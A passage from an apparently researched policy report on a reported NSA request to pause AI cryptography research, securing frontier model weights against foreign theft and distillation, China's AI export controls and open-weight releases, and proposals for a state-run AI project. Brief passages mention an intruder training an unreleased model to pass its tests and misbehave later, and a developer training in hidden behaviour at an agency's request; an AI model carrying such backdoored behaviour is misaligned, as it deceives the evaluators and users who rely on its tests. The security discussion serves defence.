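The NSA responded on 8 December that it was working with the companies against foreign spies so that the companies could develop their technology "at full speed with confidence" (The Straits Times, *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms*, 2026). It denied slowing technology down. But it did not say whether it had asked for a pause in cryptography research (DiMolfetta, *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats*, 2026). The NSA could easily have said if it had made no such request, so its silence makes the reports somewhat more believable.

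The companies did not mention a pause in their statement either. But they argued, citing the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. This suggests that someone had proposed slowing the research.

If the reports are right, the request is better evidence than the Pentagon dispute that agencies become more involved in AI as it grows more capable. The request reportedly went to Google and OpenAI as well as Anthropic, the only one of the three that the administration had fought. It concerned unreleased work that the government was not trying to buy, and officials made it because of what the developers had told them.

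### Would a pause help?

One argument for a pause is the risk of theft. VandeHei reports that intelligence officials feared China would steal the research and use it to crack encryption. A description of a mathematical shortcut may fit in a file far smaller than a model's weights, and a spy could even memorise the main idea. A pause would leave less to steal, but it would not protect the results already on the companies' computers. Publicity is also a risk, because researchers who know that a weakness exists will look harder for it.

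The second reason is time. Information is safe under the old encryption only if

years it must stay secret + years until its owner replaces the encryption < years until someone can break it

If a hospital's records must stay private for ten years and it needs four years to replace its systems, the old encryption has to hold for 14 years. Replacing the systems in one year would cut that to 11. A one-year pause in American research would at best give the hospital one extra year, and only if no rival found the weakness first. Faster replacement is therefore worth more than a pause for most organisations. But new encryption can't protect messages that a spy service has already recorded, so delaying the discovery of the weakness is the only way left to protect them.

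A pause slows Chinese researchers who would otherwise have stolen the American results, read them in a journal or produced them with an American model, but not those who can reach the same results independently. *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the objection that there is "no way to maintain a monopoly over math". Anthropic and OpenAI made their discoveries separately, which suggests that any team with a good enough model could make them too. Rosen and Covino estimate that Chinese developers will have such a model within months.

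Stopping the research also leaves defenders less informed. Without the research, neither the NSA nor the companies would have known to bring their deadlines forward. Soghoian complains that NIST, the civilian office responsible for encryption standards, named no algorithms in its only statement. He also complains that the experts who know more are, as he understands it, sworn to secrecy. So an organisation that can afford to replace only some of its systems this year can't tell which ones to replace. He worries that a rushed upgrade will cause outages. Investors had no better information, and cryptocurrencies plunged during the week of warnings, according to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026).

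A broad pause would do the most harm if it covered tests of the new standards. Governments and companies are about to spend years moving to them, and Anthropic said that its November research had lowered its long-term confidence in the type of mathematics behind some of them. If that mathematics has a serious weakness, users need to learn of it before they finish the move. A pause limited to encryption already in use would still allow these tests and work like the attack on HAWK. It would not fully protect existing encryption, because a technique discovered on a new scheme might also work on an old one.

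The NSA's own interest complicates its advice, because a shortcut known only to Americans would help it read foreign messages for as long as its targets kept the old encryption. Soghoian asks whether the NSA already knew of the weaknesses and kept them secret, a question only people with access to classified information can answer. He also thinks the government's procedure for deciding whether to disclose flaws probably does not cover attacks on the mathematics of encryption.

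The public warning is evidence against the suspicion that the NSA mainly wanted to preserve its access, because it encouraged everyone, including foreign targets, to abandon the old encryption schemes. According to VandeHei, the warning came sooner than even the companies expected. But the agency could want American systems repaired and still hope to exploit countries that are slower to replace theirs. The proposed first look would serve both aims, because an agency that learns of a weakness early can warn its own side first.

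### 1981 and 2026

In the voluntary review that began in 1981, the NSA also asked civilians for restraint in cryptography. The two arrangements differ in ways that mostly favour the older one:

| | Review of papers from 1981 | Reported pause of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What the agency wanted | To see papers before publication and suggest cuts or delays | A halt to some research |
| Who held the knowledge | The author and the NSA, which practised the same science | The developers, who then told the government |
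| Who could refuse | Any author or journal | Each developer on paper, at an unknown price |
| Who could check | A five-member panel, if an author objected | No known outside body |

The 1981 reviewers assessed existing research, and its author could continue it whatever they decided. A pause prevents the results from existing, so nobody can later judge whether stopping was a mistake. It also moves the agency from controlling what laboratories release towards directing their research. Requiring security clearances would go further, in effect letting officials decide who could work in the field. The US government normally grants clearances only to citizens, so foreign researchers at American companies would have to leave the field.

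The consequences of refusing are harder to assess. An academic who ignored the NSA in 1981 lost nothing except perhaps its goodwill. A developer in 2026 may have government contracts and a new model awaiting review, and it will remember that the Commerce Department took two Anthropic models offline in June. Caputo and colleagues reported that Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, reminded the companies in December that they had promised to act responsibly in their accord with the White House. But the government also needs the developers. It learned of these weaknesses because they volunteered the information, and they might volunteer less if each disclosure led to new restrictions.

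It is also unclear which law would make the proposed rules binding. The Invention Secrecy Act covers patent applications, and the rule that treats information as secret from its creation covers nuclear weapons. A ban on publishing mathematics would face the same constitutional objections that Bernstein raised over his encryption program. An informal request avoids these problems because, without an order, a court has little to review.

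The greatest loss since 1981 is outside scrutiny. Wallerstein could count how many papers the NSA had reviewed and in how many cases it saw a problem, but nobody outside the talks can do the same for the pause. Independent experts can still check research that is kept secret. Before Anthropic published its November paper, it showed the work to the government and to the Cryptography Incident Review Group, the independent cryptographers who then judged the attack impractical. A similar panel with clearances could examine the secret findings, decide which research to delay and set a date for the delay to end. Because only a few developers can do this work, the panel would deal with far fewer people than the reviewers of 1981 did.

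## Protecting AI companies from foreign spies

One reported motive for the pause on encryption research was to leave less for China to steal. Developers could instead continue the research and guard it better. Since June 2026, American agencies have had orders to help them.

### What a spy could take

RAND, a research institute that often works for the US government, calls weights the "crown jewels" of a developer's work. Anyone who has them gets the benefit of the data, computing power and research that went into the model. A thief still needs chips, but running a model takes far fewer than training one. As with an open-weight release, the developer can't recall a stolen copy, repair it or see how the thief uses it.

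A rival with its own chips can use stolen training methods to improve every model it builds afterwards. Research results, such as unpublished weaknesses in encryption, may be useful even without a model.

The Cipher Brief opinion article *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* treats the models developers keep in-house as the most valuable target, because they can speed up AI research. An intruder could also sabotage one of these models by training it to pass its tests and misbehave later. The best-known breaches so far exposed designs and methods. In 2023, someone got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and saw details of its technology. A court later convicted a former Google engineer of stealing thousands of pages of AI trade secrets for China's benefit.

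Distillation, or training a model on another model's answers, requires only customer accounts and a vast number of questions, not a break-in. In their September advisory, the NSA, the FBI and CISA accept that distillation is a legitimate research technique, according to Intelligence Community News' *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns*. The agencies objected to Chinese companies using it to extract restricted capabilities from American models. They named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, which they said had taken billions of tokens since 2024, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). When the White House made a similar accusation in April, the Chinese embassy called it "pure slander", PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial-scale campaigns*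 reported.

A stolen model is an exact copy, whereas a distilled model is an imitation that may do well in public tests and worse elsewhere. Stronger security against theft doesn't prevent distillation, which uses answers the developer sells to its customers. The developer can close suspicious accounts, but the rival keeps the answers it has already collected. Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, doubted that the government's plan would worry Chinese laboratories. But outsiders can't distil a model they can't use, so theft is the main danger for unreleased models.

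### RAND's security levels

A 2024 RAND report on protecting AI model weights identified 38 distinct ways to attack them, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, the security firm whose chief executive co-wrote the report. RAND also defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, based on which attackers a developer's defences could probably stop. *AI Security Priorities*, a research agenda by Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), estimates how long developers would need to reach the top three levels. The definitions in this table follow *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025).

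| Level | Attackers that the defences should usually stop | Estimated time to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | No estimate |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | No estimate |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | About one year |
| SL4 | Standard operations by the most capable hacking organisations | Two to three years |
| SL5 | Those organisations' top-priority operations | At least five years, with government help |

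A developer at security level 3 (SL3) can stop criminals but probably not a leading intelligence service. At SL4, it can stop most of such a service's routine attacks. SL5 is meant to protect against a service that has made the developer one of its most important targets. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft from a non-profit task force, describes an attack at that level as the equivalent of 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion.

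Their draft would put a developer's most sensitive models on a network with no outside connection. The weights would stay in enclaves, parts of that network where only approved programs could run. A spy might read data from the computers' stray radio signals, so shielded racks would cut the power of those signals by a factor of ten billion. Staff would enter only in pairs. The draft also calls for chips that protect a model even if an intruder controls the rest of the computer. Today's commercial chips don't meet that requirement, and manufacturers need years to change their designs.

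Another rule limits how fast data can leave an enclave, so that the weights stay safe even if other defences fail:

time to copy the weights = size of the file ÷ speed of the connection

Suppose a model's weights take up one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. At 10 gigabits a second, a thief could copy them in 13 minutes. At one megabit a second, copying them would take 93 days, and the developer would have a good chance of noticing. But even at that slower speed, a one-megabyte document describing a training method would get out in eight seconds. The numbers are invented, but they show why physical defences protect weights much better than ideas, whose secrecy depends on the people who know them.

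The agenda's time estimates are expert judgements, and some of its authors work for Irregular, which sells the kinds of tests and audits they recommend. They disclose this conflict, and RAND had independent reviewers check the work. The task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 sooner than the agenda estimates, by 2028 or 2029. Three of the agenda's authors also contributed to the draft standard, so the dates may differ more because one is a forecast and the other a goal than because the two groups disagree.

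### Where the developers stand

Lisa Thiergart, the draft standard's first listed author, gave her own estimate in *Security*, a talk about data centres and weights. She thought most leading developers had nearly finished SL2 and were moving into SL3, and that a few might be starting on SL4. She said none of this was public.

Anthropic's published rules fit her estimate. Its 2025 security standard, ASL-3, covered criminals, terrorists, corporate spies and the company's own employees. But it covered state hackers only if they used broad, untargeted methods, according to passages quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). That is close to RAND's SL3, although the two scales are separate. Anthropic expected to need protection against theft by states later, especially if AI progress accelerated dramatically. According to the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Responsible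 Scaling Policy v3*, the company's 2026 policy kept ASL-3 for its own models but recommended that the industry guard against insiders, including chief executives, and named SL4.

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report describes how a few contractors at its suppliers exploited a flaw to get a key to the company's models and used them for unauthorised purposes. The route stayed open for several weeks, and for about two of them it gave access to Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic learned of the problem only through an outside tip. It closed the route the same day, and nobody took any weights, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The contractors could still see the models' answers, which is all the access that distillation requires.

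### Help from the agencies

Section 4(c) of the White House's NSPM-11 gave the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA until early October 2026 to form partnerships with "willing" companies. The NSA was to act through its AI Security Center, its office for protecting AI systems. The agencies may offer:

- intelligence about who is attacking developers and how
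- joint exercises in which testers attack AI systems to find weaknesses
- help with vetting staff
- security research that companies can't do alone
- protection for data centres, both physical and digital

Rosen and Covino had proposed something similar while the White House was still considering its options. They wanted the AI Security Center to extend its industry partnerships to frontier developers and data centres, so that it could help detect threats.

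Government agencies can give AI companies help that no security firm can. Intercepted messages might reveal that a foreign intelligence service has recruited an engineer, which a reference check would not uncover. Government hackers also know methods of attack that private testers have never seen. But an agency that wants to protect its sources may give a warning too vague to act on. The Cipher Brief article argues that partnerships with AI companies also help the government, because without them Chinese hackers could know more about unreleased American models than American officials do.

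When the NSA announced its collaboration with developers on 8 December, it said foreign services were "actively targeting their models, research, and people", Lotz reported. The statement does not make clear how much of the list in section 4(c) the companies are getting. An agency that helps companies vet their staff voluntarily could later make the vetting compulsory, as the NSA is reportedly considering for code-breaking research.

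Developers could also move sensitive work to the Energy Department's national laboratories, which already guard nuclear secrets. CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships* suggests that a foreign service might hesitate to break in, because the United States could mistake the theft of commercial secrets for spying on nuclear weapons. But the same mistake could turn an ordinary theft into a crisis. Spies might also avoid the laboratories and attack less secure partners that share data with them.

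### Vetting the staff

Gekker and colleagues argue that ordinary background checks are too weak for frontier AI developers, pointing to North Koreans who got American technology jobs with stolen identities. An ordinary employer checks criminal records and past jobs. Investigators for a US security clearance also examine finances, foreign contacts, drug use and mental health treatment, and may use a polygraph.

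Vetting is easier to do well if few people need it. Suppose that each person with access has the same small chance *p* of working for a foreign service. Then

chance that at least one of *n* people is a spy = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If each person with access to the weights has a 0.1% chance of being a spy, the chance of at least one spy is 63% among 1,000 people and 5% among 50. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why RAND recommended reducing the number of people with access before relying on better checks to catch any remaining spies.

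Frontier labs employ many foreign nationals, who normally can't get US clearances. If a rule shut them out of sensitive work, some would join competitors abroad and take with them the ideas the rule was supposed to protect.

Thiergart and colleagues propose a private vetting system with five levels of access. Employees would fill in a questionnaire modelled on the government's, and the company would screen them again every 13 to 18 months. The system could include foreign staff, but a company can't search intelligence files. The draft leaves open whether private vetting is good enough for SL5. Gekker and colleagues suggest that the government check people for links to foreign intelligence without granting a formal clearance. For most staff, this compromise looks better than either private vetting alone or a formal clearance, though the government may know little about people who have spent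 most of their lives abroad.

### Slower and more secretive research

AI researchers often write a few lines of code, run them on a model and change them minutes later. The draft standard forbids this inside an enclave, where every program must pass tests and be digitally signed before it runs. Researchers could still experiment more freely elsewhere on the closed network. The speed limit on outgoing data may also make it impossible to train one model across several distant sites. As a speculative workaround, the draft mentions carrying updates between sites once a day on storage devices.

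A developer that accepts these delays while its rivals don't could lose its lead. Gekker and colleagues think the same requirements for all developers would help, along with public money for protection that benefits the country more than the company. But American rules would not slow developers in other countries.

Secrecy also makes it harder for researchers to learn from one another. Gekker and colleagues observe that when one organisation discovers an attack or failure, others often don't learn of it until it happens again. Outsiders also can't check a developer's claims about safety if it keeps every result secret. Geller (2026) reports in *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* that leading companies and independent experts think controls on encryption research would harm national security.

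To protect their models, developers can keep the weights and the training methods that give them an advantage secret and still publish how a model failed a safety test. Some findings are harder to classify, since a detailed account of a failure may reveal how the developer trained the model. But a developer that keeps too much secret will find it harder to concentrate its defences on the few secrets a rival most wants.

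### The NSA and users' conversations

An intelligence agency that helps an AI developer watch its network for intruders might see some of what people tell chatbots about their health, work and marriages. NSPM-11 forbids unauthorised surveillance in general terms, but section 4(c) sets no limit on what an agency may keep or use from its work with a company. The privacy group EPIC complains in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI* that the memorandum gives agencies little guidance on protecting civil liberties.

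The privacy problem is manageable for weight theft, because the network that holds the weights and research doesn't need to hold customers' conversations, so the NSA could test it without seeing them. The problem is harder for distillation, which section 4(c) names as one of the threats the partnerships should address, because someone has to look for patterns in what customers ask. Developers could do the searching themselves and send the agency only the details of suspicious accounts. A contract or law would have to require this, since customers have no way to check.

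### State control or private contractors

Some people fear that the need for SL5 leads by itself to state control. Only the government can supply the secret intelligence and some of the legal powers that SL5 requires, and companies have little commercial reason to pay for the rest. That reason is weaker still under the draft standard, which keeps the model on a network with no outside connection. The model can't answer customers' questions over the internet, so its developer must make money from it in some other way. If the state provides the sites, the vetting and the income, it will have a large say in the research no matter who owns the company.

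Defence contractors show that SL5 need not lead to nationalisation. Private firms such as Lockheed Martin build secret weapons with cleared staff in guarded buildings, and they still belong to their shareholders. NSPM-11 points towards a similar arrangement by offering developers technical support "similar to that given to Defense Industrial Base partners". But a developer in this position could still lose control of its most advanced models. The government is the main buyer of contractors' weapons, decides which foreign countries may have them and can end a contractor's secret work by withdrawing its clearance.

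A developer could limit the state's influence by applying SL5 security to only part of its work. Boeing sells airliners to the public and builds fighter jets for the military under much stricter rules. An AI company could keep a few research models in a closed network and sell others online with SL3 or SL4 protection, which Gekker and colleagues think companies can reach with private investment. This division would be less stable than Boeing's, because a secret research model may become a product the following year.

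The case for stronger security also depends on how long a stolen model stays valuable. By Rosen and Covino's estimate of China's lag, a thief who steals an ordinary model gains less than a year, which is a weak reason to reorganise an industry. The draft standard is meant for a developer close to automating AI research, where a few months' lead might grow into a much longer one. Secure buildings and chips take years to prepare, so companies and agencies have to start before they know whether they will need them. They could begin inexpensively with the small pilot that Rosen and Covino recommend, which would test the cost of running models under high security.

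Before a developer accepts more security help from the government, it needs to know what happens if the two have a dispute. The Pentagon excluded Anthropic over a contract term even though it had cleared the company for Top Secret work. A developer that also relied on the state for its buildings and staff checks would find it much harder to refuse such a term. Gekker and colleagues recommend written rules on who decides what, and independent audits, perhaps by a joint board of government and industry. Those rules would protect developers better if they also barred agencies from withdrawing security help over an unrelated dispute.

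## China: state direction alongside openly released models

Chinese developers were publishing their model weights for anyone to download while American agencies were helping American developers protect theirs from Chinese spies. China's government has wider formal powers over its companies than the US government has over Anthropic or OpenAI, but the export rules it proposed in October 2026 would still make it fairly easy to release models openly.

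### What the state can demand

Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law, passed in 2017, obliges all organisations and citizens to "support, assist and cooperate with" state intelligence work in accordance with the law, and to keep secret what they learn about it. Unlike its American counterpart, the law covers every company, not just communications providers, and creates no court to review requests. Huawei's lawyers argued in 2018 that the law does not require firms to build hidden access into their products. The wording allows that reading, but a company would struggle to insist on it when an intelligence agency makes a request.

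Little is known about whether intelligence officers have used this law on AI developers. Anyone who helps must stay silent, so the lack of known cases is weak evidence that there are none.

The Ministry of State Security (MSS) spies abroad and hunts foreign spies at home. Its best-documented link to frontier AI concerns software flaws. Since September 2021, companies that supply network products in China have had to report flaws in them to the industry ministry within 48 hours. Researchers at the Atlantic Council concluded in 2023 that these reports also reach the MSS, which could then exploit a flaw before anyone repairs it. If Chinese models find flaws faster, the MSS will presumably learn of more of them. Anthropic has no comparable duty to tell the NSA about the flaws Mythos finds.

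The evidence for travel limits comes from unnamed sources. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States, partly out of fear that they would reveal secrets. *The Information* reported that DeepSeek's parent company was holding some employees' passports.

### Registering a chatbot

State control over public AI services is much better documented. Since August 2023, a company that offers generative AI to the public in mainland China has had to pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the internet regulator if the service could influence public opinion. Under a 2024 technical standard, the developer must test the model on at least 500 questions it should refuse and 500 it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first set and no more than 5% of the second.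 The standard's list of risks begins with content that violates "core socialist values", so political control is a large part of its purpose.

Scholars disagree about how demanding this filing is. ChinaTalk's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* contrasts Angela Huyue Zhang, who cites lawyers' observation that many firms now only register, with Matt Sheehan, who describes regulators withholding acceptance until a model satisfied them. If Sheehan is right, China has had de facto licensing of chatbots since well before Washington restricted Fable. Help with a filing costs a modest 15,000 to 80,000 yuan, according to ChinaTalk's *Making Money in Chinese AI Safety*, and some local governments pay much larger subsidies to firms that have filed.

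These rules apply to services offered to the public in China, so they don't by themselves cover model weights that a developer posts online for foreigners to run.

China still has little general legislation on AI. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, requires the state to strengthen the security supervision of AI but sets no detailed duties for companies. According to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance*, the legislature has included AI in its work plans but has not published a draft of a general AI law. In February 2025, China also launched an association that the Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes as the country's self-declared counterpart to bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute, though the association's Chinese name refers to a research network, not a government office.

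### The export proposal of October 2026

Meta's attempt to buy the developer of the AI agent Manus pushed Beijing towards export controls on AI. According to *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (Rong 荣, 2026), a Chinese magazine article on the new rules, the company moved its headquarters and core staff from China to Singapore in the summer of 2025. That December, Meta announced that it would buy the company for $2 billion to $2.5 billion. Chinese ministries opened an investigation within two weeks and prohibited the purchase in April 2026. Manus called off the deal in August.

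According to a Reuters report of 7 July, summarised by the risk consultancy RANE (2026), officials had by then met developers to discuss wider limits on both closed and open-weight models, and might make leaking a company's AI technology an offence under the National Security Law of 2015. The Ministry of Commerce led the talks. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls* describes options ranging from light registration to keeping the most capable future models inside China.

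The published proposal was milder. On 16 October China's Ministry of Commerce (商务部, 2026) and the science ministry proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's list of banned and restricted exports, 23 of them in AI. They took comments until 15 November but required exporters to register immediately, before the list was final. A developer must register if it sells covered technology abroad, licenses it for foreign use or comes under foreign ownership, as Manus nearly did.

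The ministry's spokesman explained the treatment of different exports in CCTV News' *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (央视新闻, 2026):

| What a Chinese developer does with a restricted model | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|
| Sells access through a website, app or programming interface | Outside the controls |
| Installs it on a foreign customer's servers | Needs an export licence |
| Installs it on the developer's own cloud abroad | Simplified, automatic licence |
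| Publishes the technology as open source | Simplified, automatic licence, granted almost on filing |
| Exports technology that is already public | Outside the controls |

The last two rows apply before and after a model is first published. A developer preparing to publish a restricted model for the first time would have to notify the state, which intends to approve almost immediately. Once the model is out, the controls no longer apply, which makes sense because they would have no effect. The state would learn of each important release in advance and could refuse approval if it decided to stop granting it automatically.

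China would ban some AI exports altogether. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) lists models trained on the most sensitive national data, and agents built for defence, core government work or critical infrastructure. The ban would also cover AI that generates and mutates malicious code, while AI that helps find software flaws would only be restricted.

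According to Rong, the draft would restrict a large model's core technology if it meets any one of these conditions:

- its training took at least 10^26 calculations
- it has at least two trillion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training
- it ranks among the ten most capable in the world

Moonshot's Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 all exceed the second limit. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, does not, but its ranking would still bring it within the draft's scope. The exemption for public technology covers DeepSeek's model and the open versions of Kimi and Qwen, but not ERNIE 5.0, which is closed. The draft is therefore stricter with companies that keep their models closed than with those that release them openly.

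Chinese developers can read these limits, whereas the NSA's threshold for covered models is classified. Only the ranking is hard to predict, because a model's place depends on competing models and on who does the ranking.

The spokesman gave misuse as the main reason for the AI controls. He warned of attacks on critical infrastructure, defence and government systems, and said the rules were not aimed at any country. The risk of misuse explains the ban on malicious code, but it explains the size and ranking conditions less well, because they would cover a leading model even if it were useless for hacking. The Manus case suggests a second aim of keeping valuable technology Chinese. Capability matters to both aims because a more capable model can be both more dangerous and more valuable.

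### Kimi K3.1 Pro

The Beijing company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October, a week after the proposal. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reported that the company describes the model as in the three-trillion-parameter class. That size is above the proposed limit. At first customers could use the model only through Moonshot, but the company published the weights on 4 November.

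Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data before releasing the weights. This cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. The previous model had scored 33%, so the filtering removed 9.5 points, or about a sixth, of what would have been a 57.5-point gain.

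It still doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, which would matter in an attack with many steps. But attackers can usually try again, and a model that passes 81% of a hacking test is clearly useful to them. The small effect fits Anthropic's explanation of Mythos, that hacking skill comes largely from general programming skill. Moonshot could remove the lessons on attacking computers, but removing the programming skill as well would ruin the product.

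It is unclear whether the government asked for the cut. The proposal came too late to explain a change in training data on its own, but the Ministry of Commerce had consulted leading companies beforehand. Moonshot also had reason to worry about US sanctions. After the release of Kimi K3, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of imposing them over distillation, according to the consultancy Trivium China. Simple caution would also explain the decision.

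It is also unclear whether Moonshot registered the release. On 22 October, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed the process (*China won't stop its AI from going global*, 2026). They needed less than a week, so registration has not been much of an obstacle so far.

### Before release and after it

Moonshot published Kimi's weights 12 days after launching the model, and from then on no agency could change what the public had received. Before then, officials could have tested the model, asked Moonshot to filter more of the training data, let hospitals and banks use the model first, or delayed the weights while software companies repaired flaws it had found. With China's legal powers, they could probably have stopped publication.

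After 4 November none of this was possible. Moonshot can still correct its own online service, but it can't control copies on other people's computers. A government can order websites to take the file down, but anyone who has already downloaded it can share it again. Agencies can still prosecute people who use the model for crime. They can also study the model to learn what attackers will be able to do, and urge organisations to repair their systems.

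Copying a model's weights is easier than running the model. A model with three trillion parameters, stored at half a byte each, takes up 1.5 terabytes, and holding it in memory requires at least 11 chips with 141 gigabytes each. That is more hardware than a hobbyist would have at home, but a criminal group could easily rent it by the hour. A state that controls chips could therefore make misuse a little harder, but far less so than if it controlled the weights.

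A new owner can also retrain the model. Filtering the training data withstands this better than teaching a model to refuse, because retraining can quickly remove refusals but has to supply the missing knowledge. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues showed this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by filtering text related to biological weapons out of a small model's training data. The model resisted attempts to restore the knowledge with up to 300 million tokens of such text, but it could still use dangerous information it was given, for example through a search tool. Filtering is less promising against hacking, because manuals and working examples are easy to find online and Kimi already has most of the skill.

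### The trade-off for any country

Open-weight models are cheap to adopt and hard to take away once downloaded. A Canadian firm running one would have kept its access to that model when the June order took Fable 5 offline. But the firm can count on only the version it already has, because the developer can keep the next one closed.

A downloaded model can also protect its users from the developer's own government. Questions sent to a chatbot hosted in China may fall within reach of the National Intelligence Law, but a copy running on a disconnected computer outside China sends nothing to Beijing. The remaining risk is that the developer might have trained in some hidden behaviour at an agency's request. Outsiders may miss such behaviour, but they can search for it without permission or a time limit and repeat one another's tests, which they can't do with the unreleased models that Britain's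 institute examines.

The drawback of releasing a model's weights openly is that the developer can't refuse anyone, including a foreign army or a gang of extortionists. Reuters reported in 2024 that researchers linked to the Chinese military had adapted Meta's open-weight Llama for military use, although Meta's licence forbade this. A dispute like Anthropic's with the Pentagon over autonomous weapons and surveillance could hardly arise over an open-weight model, because the military could download it without the developer's agreement.

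Whether a country gains or loses on balance from open weights depends on its position. A country with no frontier developer gains a great deal and gives up little control, because it never had any, while the country with the best closed models has more to lose.

### How much time gatekeeping buys

Holding back a closed model protects the public only until an open-weight model can do the same things. If officials need some of that time to test the model and decide what to do, then

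time left for repairs = lag between closed and open models − time spent on testing and deciding

Mahmood estimates the lag at three months. Rosen and Covino estimate seven to eight months, but for all Chinese AI, not only open models. If testing and deciding take one month, defenders have two months on the first estimate and six or seven on the second. A large software company can repair its main products in two months, but a hospital that replaces equipment every ten years is not safe on either estimate.

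One case fits the shorter figure. On 7 July, three months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, RANE reported that GLM 5.2 from the Chinese developer Z.ai was almost as good as Mythos Preview at finding software flaws. But Mythos's lead was always clearer in writing exploits than in finding flaws, so the full lag may have been longer.

Even after the open model is released, defenders with early access to the newest closed models would keep some advantage for as long as the gap lasted. Rosen and Covino estimate that model performance, a loose measure, doubles every four months. At that rate, closed models would be about 1.7 times as capable as their open rivals if the lag were three months, and four times as capable if it were eight.

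The lag can also change. Delaying a model's release also delays rivals who would distil it, but not those who reach the same ability independently, so American gatekeeping becomes less useful as Chinese research improves. The only other way to lengthen the lag is to delay the open models themselves, and because the strongest of these are Chinese, that decision is mostly Beijing's.

### Will Beijing close its best models?

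The summer talks, in which officials considered keeping the most capable future models at home, are the best evidence that Beijing might do so. The October proposal would give officials a way to do it without a new law, because the Ministry of Commerce can revise the list and has promised to keep adjusting it. Chinese officials also have a growing security reason to restrict releases. An open-weight model that finds flaws in American software can also find them in Chinese software, and Beijing can't limit downloads to friendly countries.

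However, the government chose to favour open release rather than restrict it. The spokesman said that China wanted to encourage open source, and promised extra help for member countries of its World AI Cooperation Organization. Analysts at Trivium China likewise interpreted President Xi Jinping's speech at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference to mean that China would stay committed to open source while tightening supervision. Two companies completed registration within days, and Moonshot published a model well above the size limit less than three weeks after the proposal.

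Open release also suits a country that is behind in AI. It wins foreign users who might otherwise pay an American company, and those users supply their own chips, which China lacks. A developer that is behind gives away little by publishing a model, because its rivals already have a better one. If a Chinese developer took the lead, publishing its best model would give American companies the same capabilities.

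For now, Beijing seems more likely to block the open release of particular models than to end open release altogether. It would probably start with a model that clearly led the world, one trained on sensitive state data, or one whose hacking ability alarmed the MSS. Companies may also keep models closed for their own reasons, as Baidu did with ERNIE 5.0, so a closed Chinese model would not by itself show that policy had changed. A refused or long-delayed licence for an open release would be much clearer evidence, provided the developer were allowed to disclose it.

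## Proposals for a single state-run AI project

China's government steers several rival companies and lets them publish their models. Some American proposals would give the US government much tighter control by bringing all or most of the country's frontier AI development into a single project that the state owns or directs. Officials would then run the research instead of using, testing or delaying what companies produce. No government had announced such a project by December 2026.

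### A forecast and a recommendation

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known forecast of a state-run AI project in 2024. In *IV. The Project*, an essay in his series *Situational Awareness*, he predicted "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028. He expected Washington to become alarmed in about 2026 or 2027 after a frightening demonstration, such as a model hacking critical systems by itself. The leading developers would then merge more or less voluntarily, Congress would spend trillions of dollars on chips and power, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site.

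The first part of his prediction has held up well. Claude Mythos alarmed officials in 2026, and security agencies became much more involved. But the developers still compete, and the White House secretly requested $9 billion, not trillions, for the spy agencies' chips and buildings. His deadline has not passed, so the rest may still come true. His wording is also loose. He thought the companies might stay private and deal with the Pentagon much as Boeing does, so a few large contracts could arguably count as success. A merger of the leading developers would be much clearer evidence that he was right.

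In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence (AGI). This was the first recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), which all 12 commissioners voted for. They wanted Congress to authorise long contracts for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and to have the Pentagon give AI supplies a "DX rating", its highest priority. A factory with a DX order for chips or transformers must fill it before any other customer's order.

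Neither measure would merge the developers, so the commission was proposing funding and priority more than a centralised project. A year later, its top recommendation was instead a new federal body for economic statecraft, according to The Tribune's *US-China Commission flags 10 urgent recommendations for US Congress*.

### The Genesis Mission

President Trump's November 2025 order launching the Genesis Mission also invokes the Manhattan Project. But its purpose is to turn government data into scientific discoveries with the help of companies and universities (Beaumont, 2025, *Trump orders ‘Genesis Mission’ for AI companies to work on scientific breakthroughs*). The fields include biotechnology, nuclear energy, space and semiconductors (BusinessWorld, *Trump aims to boost AI innovation, build platform to harness government data*).

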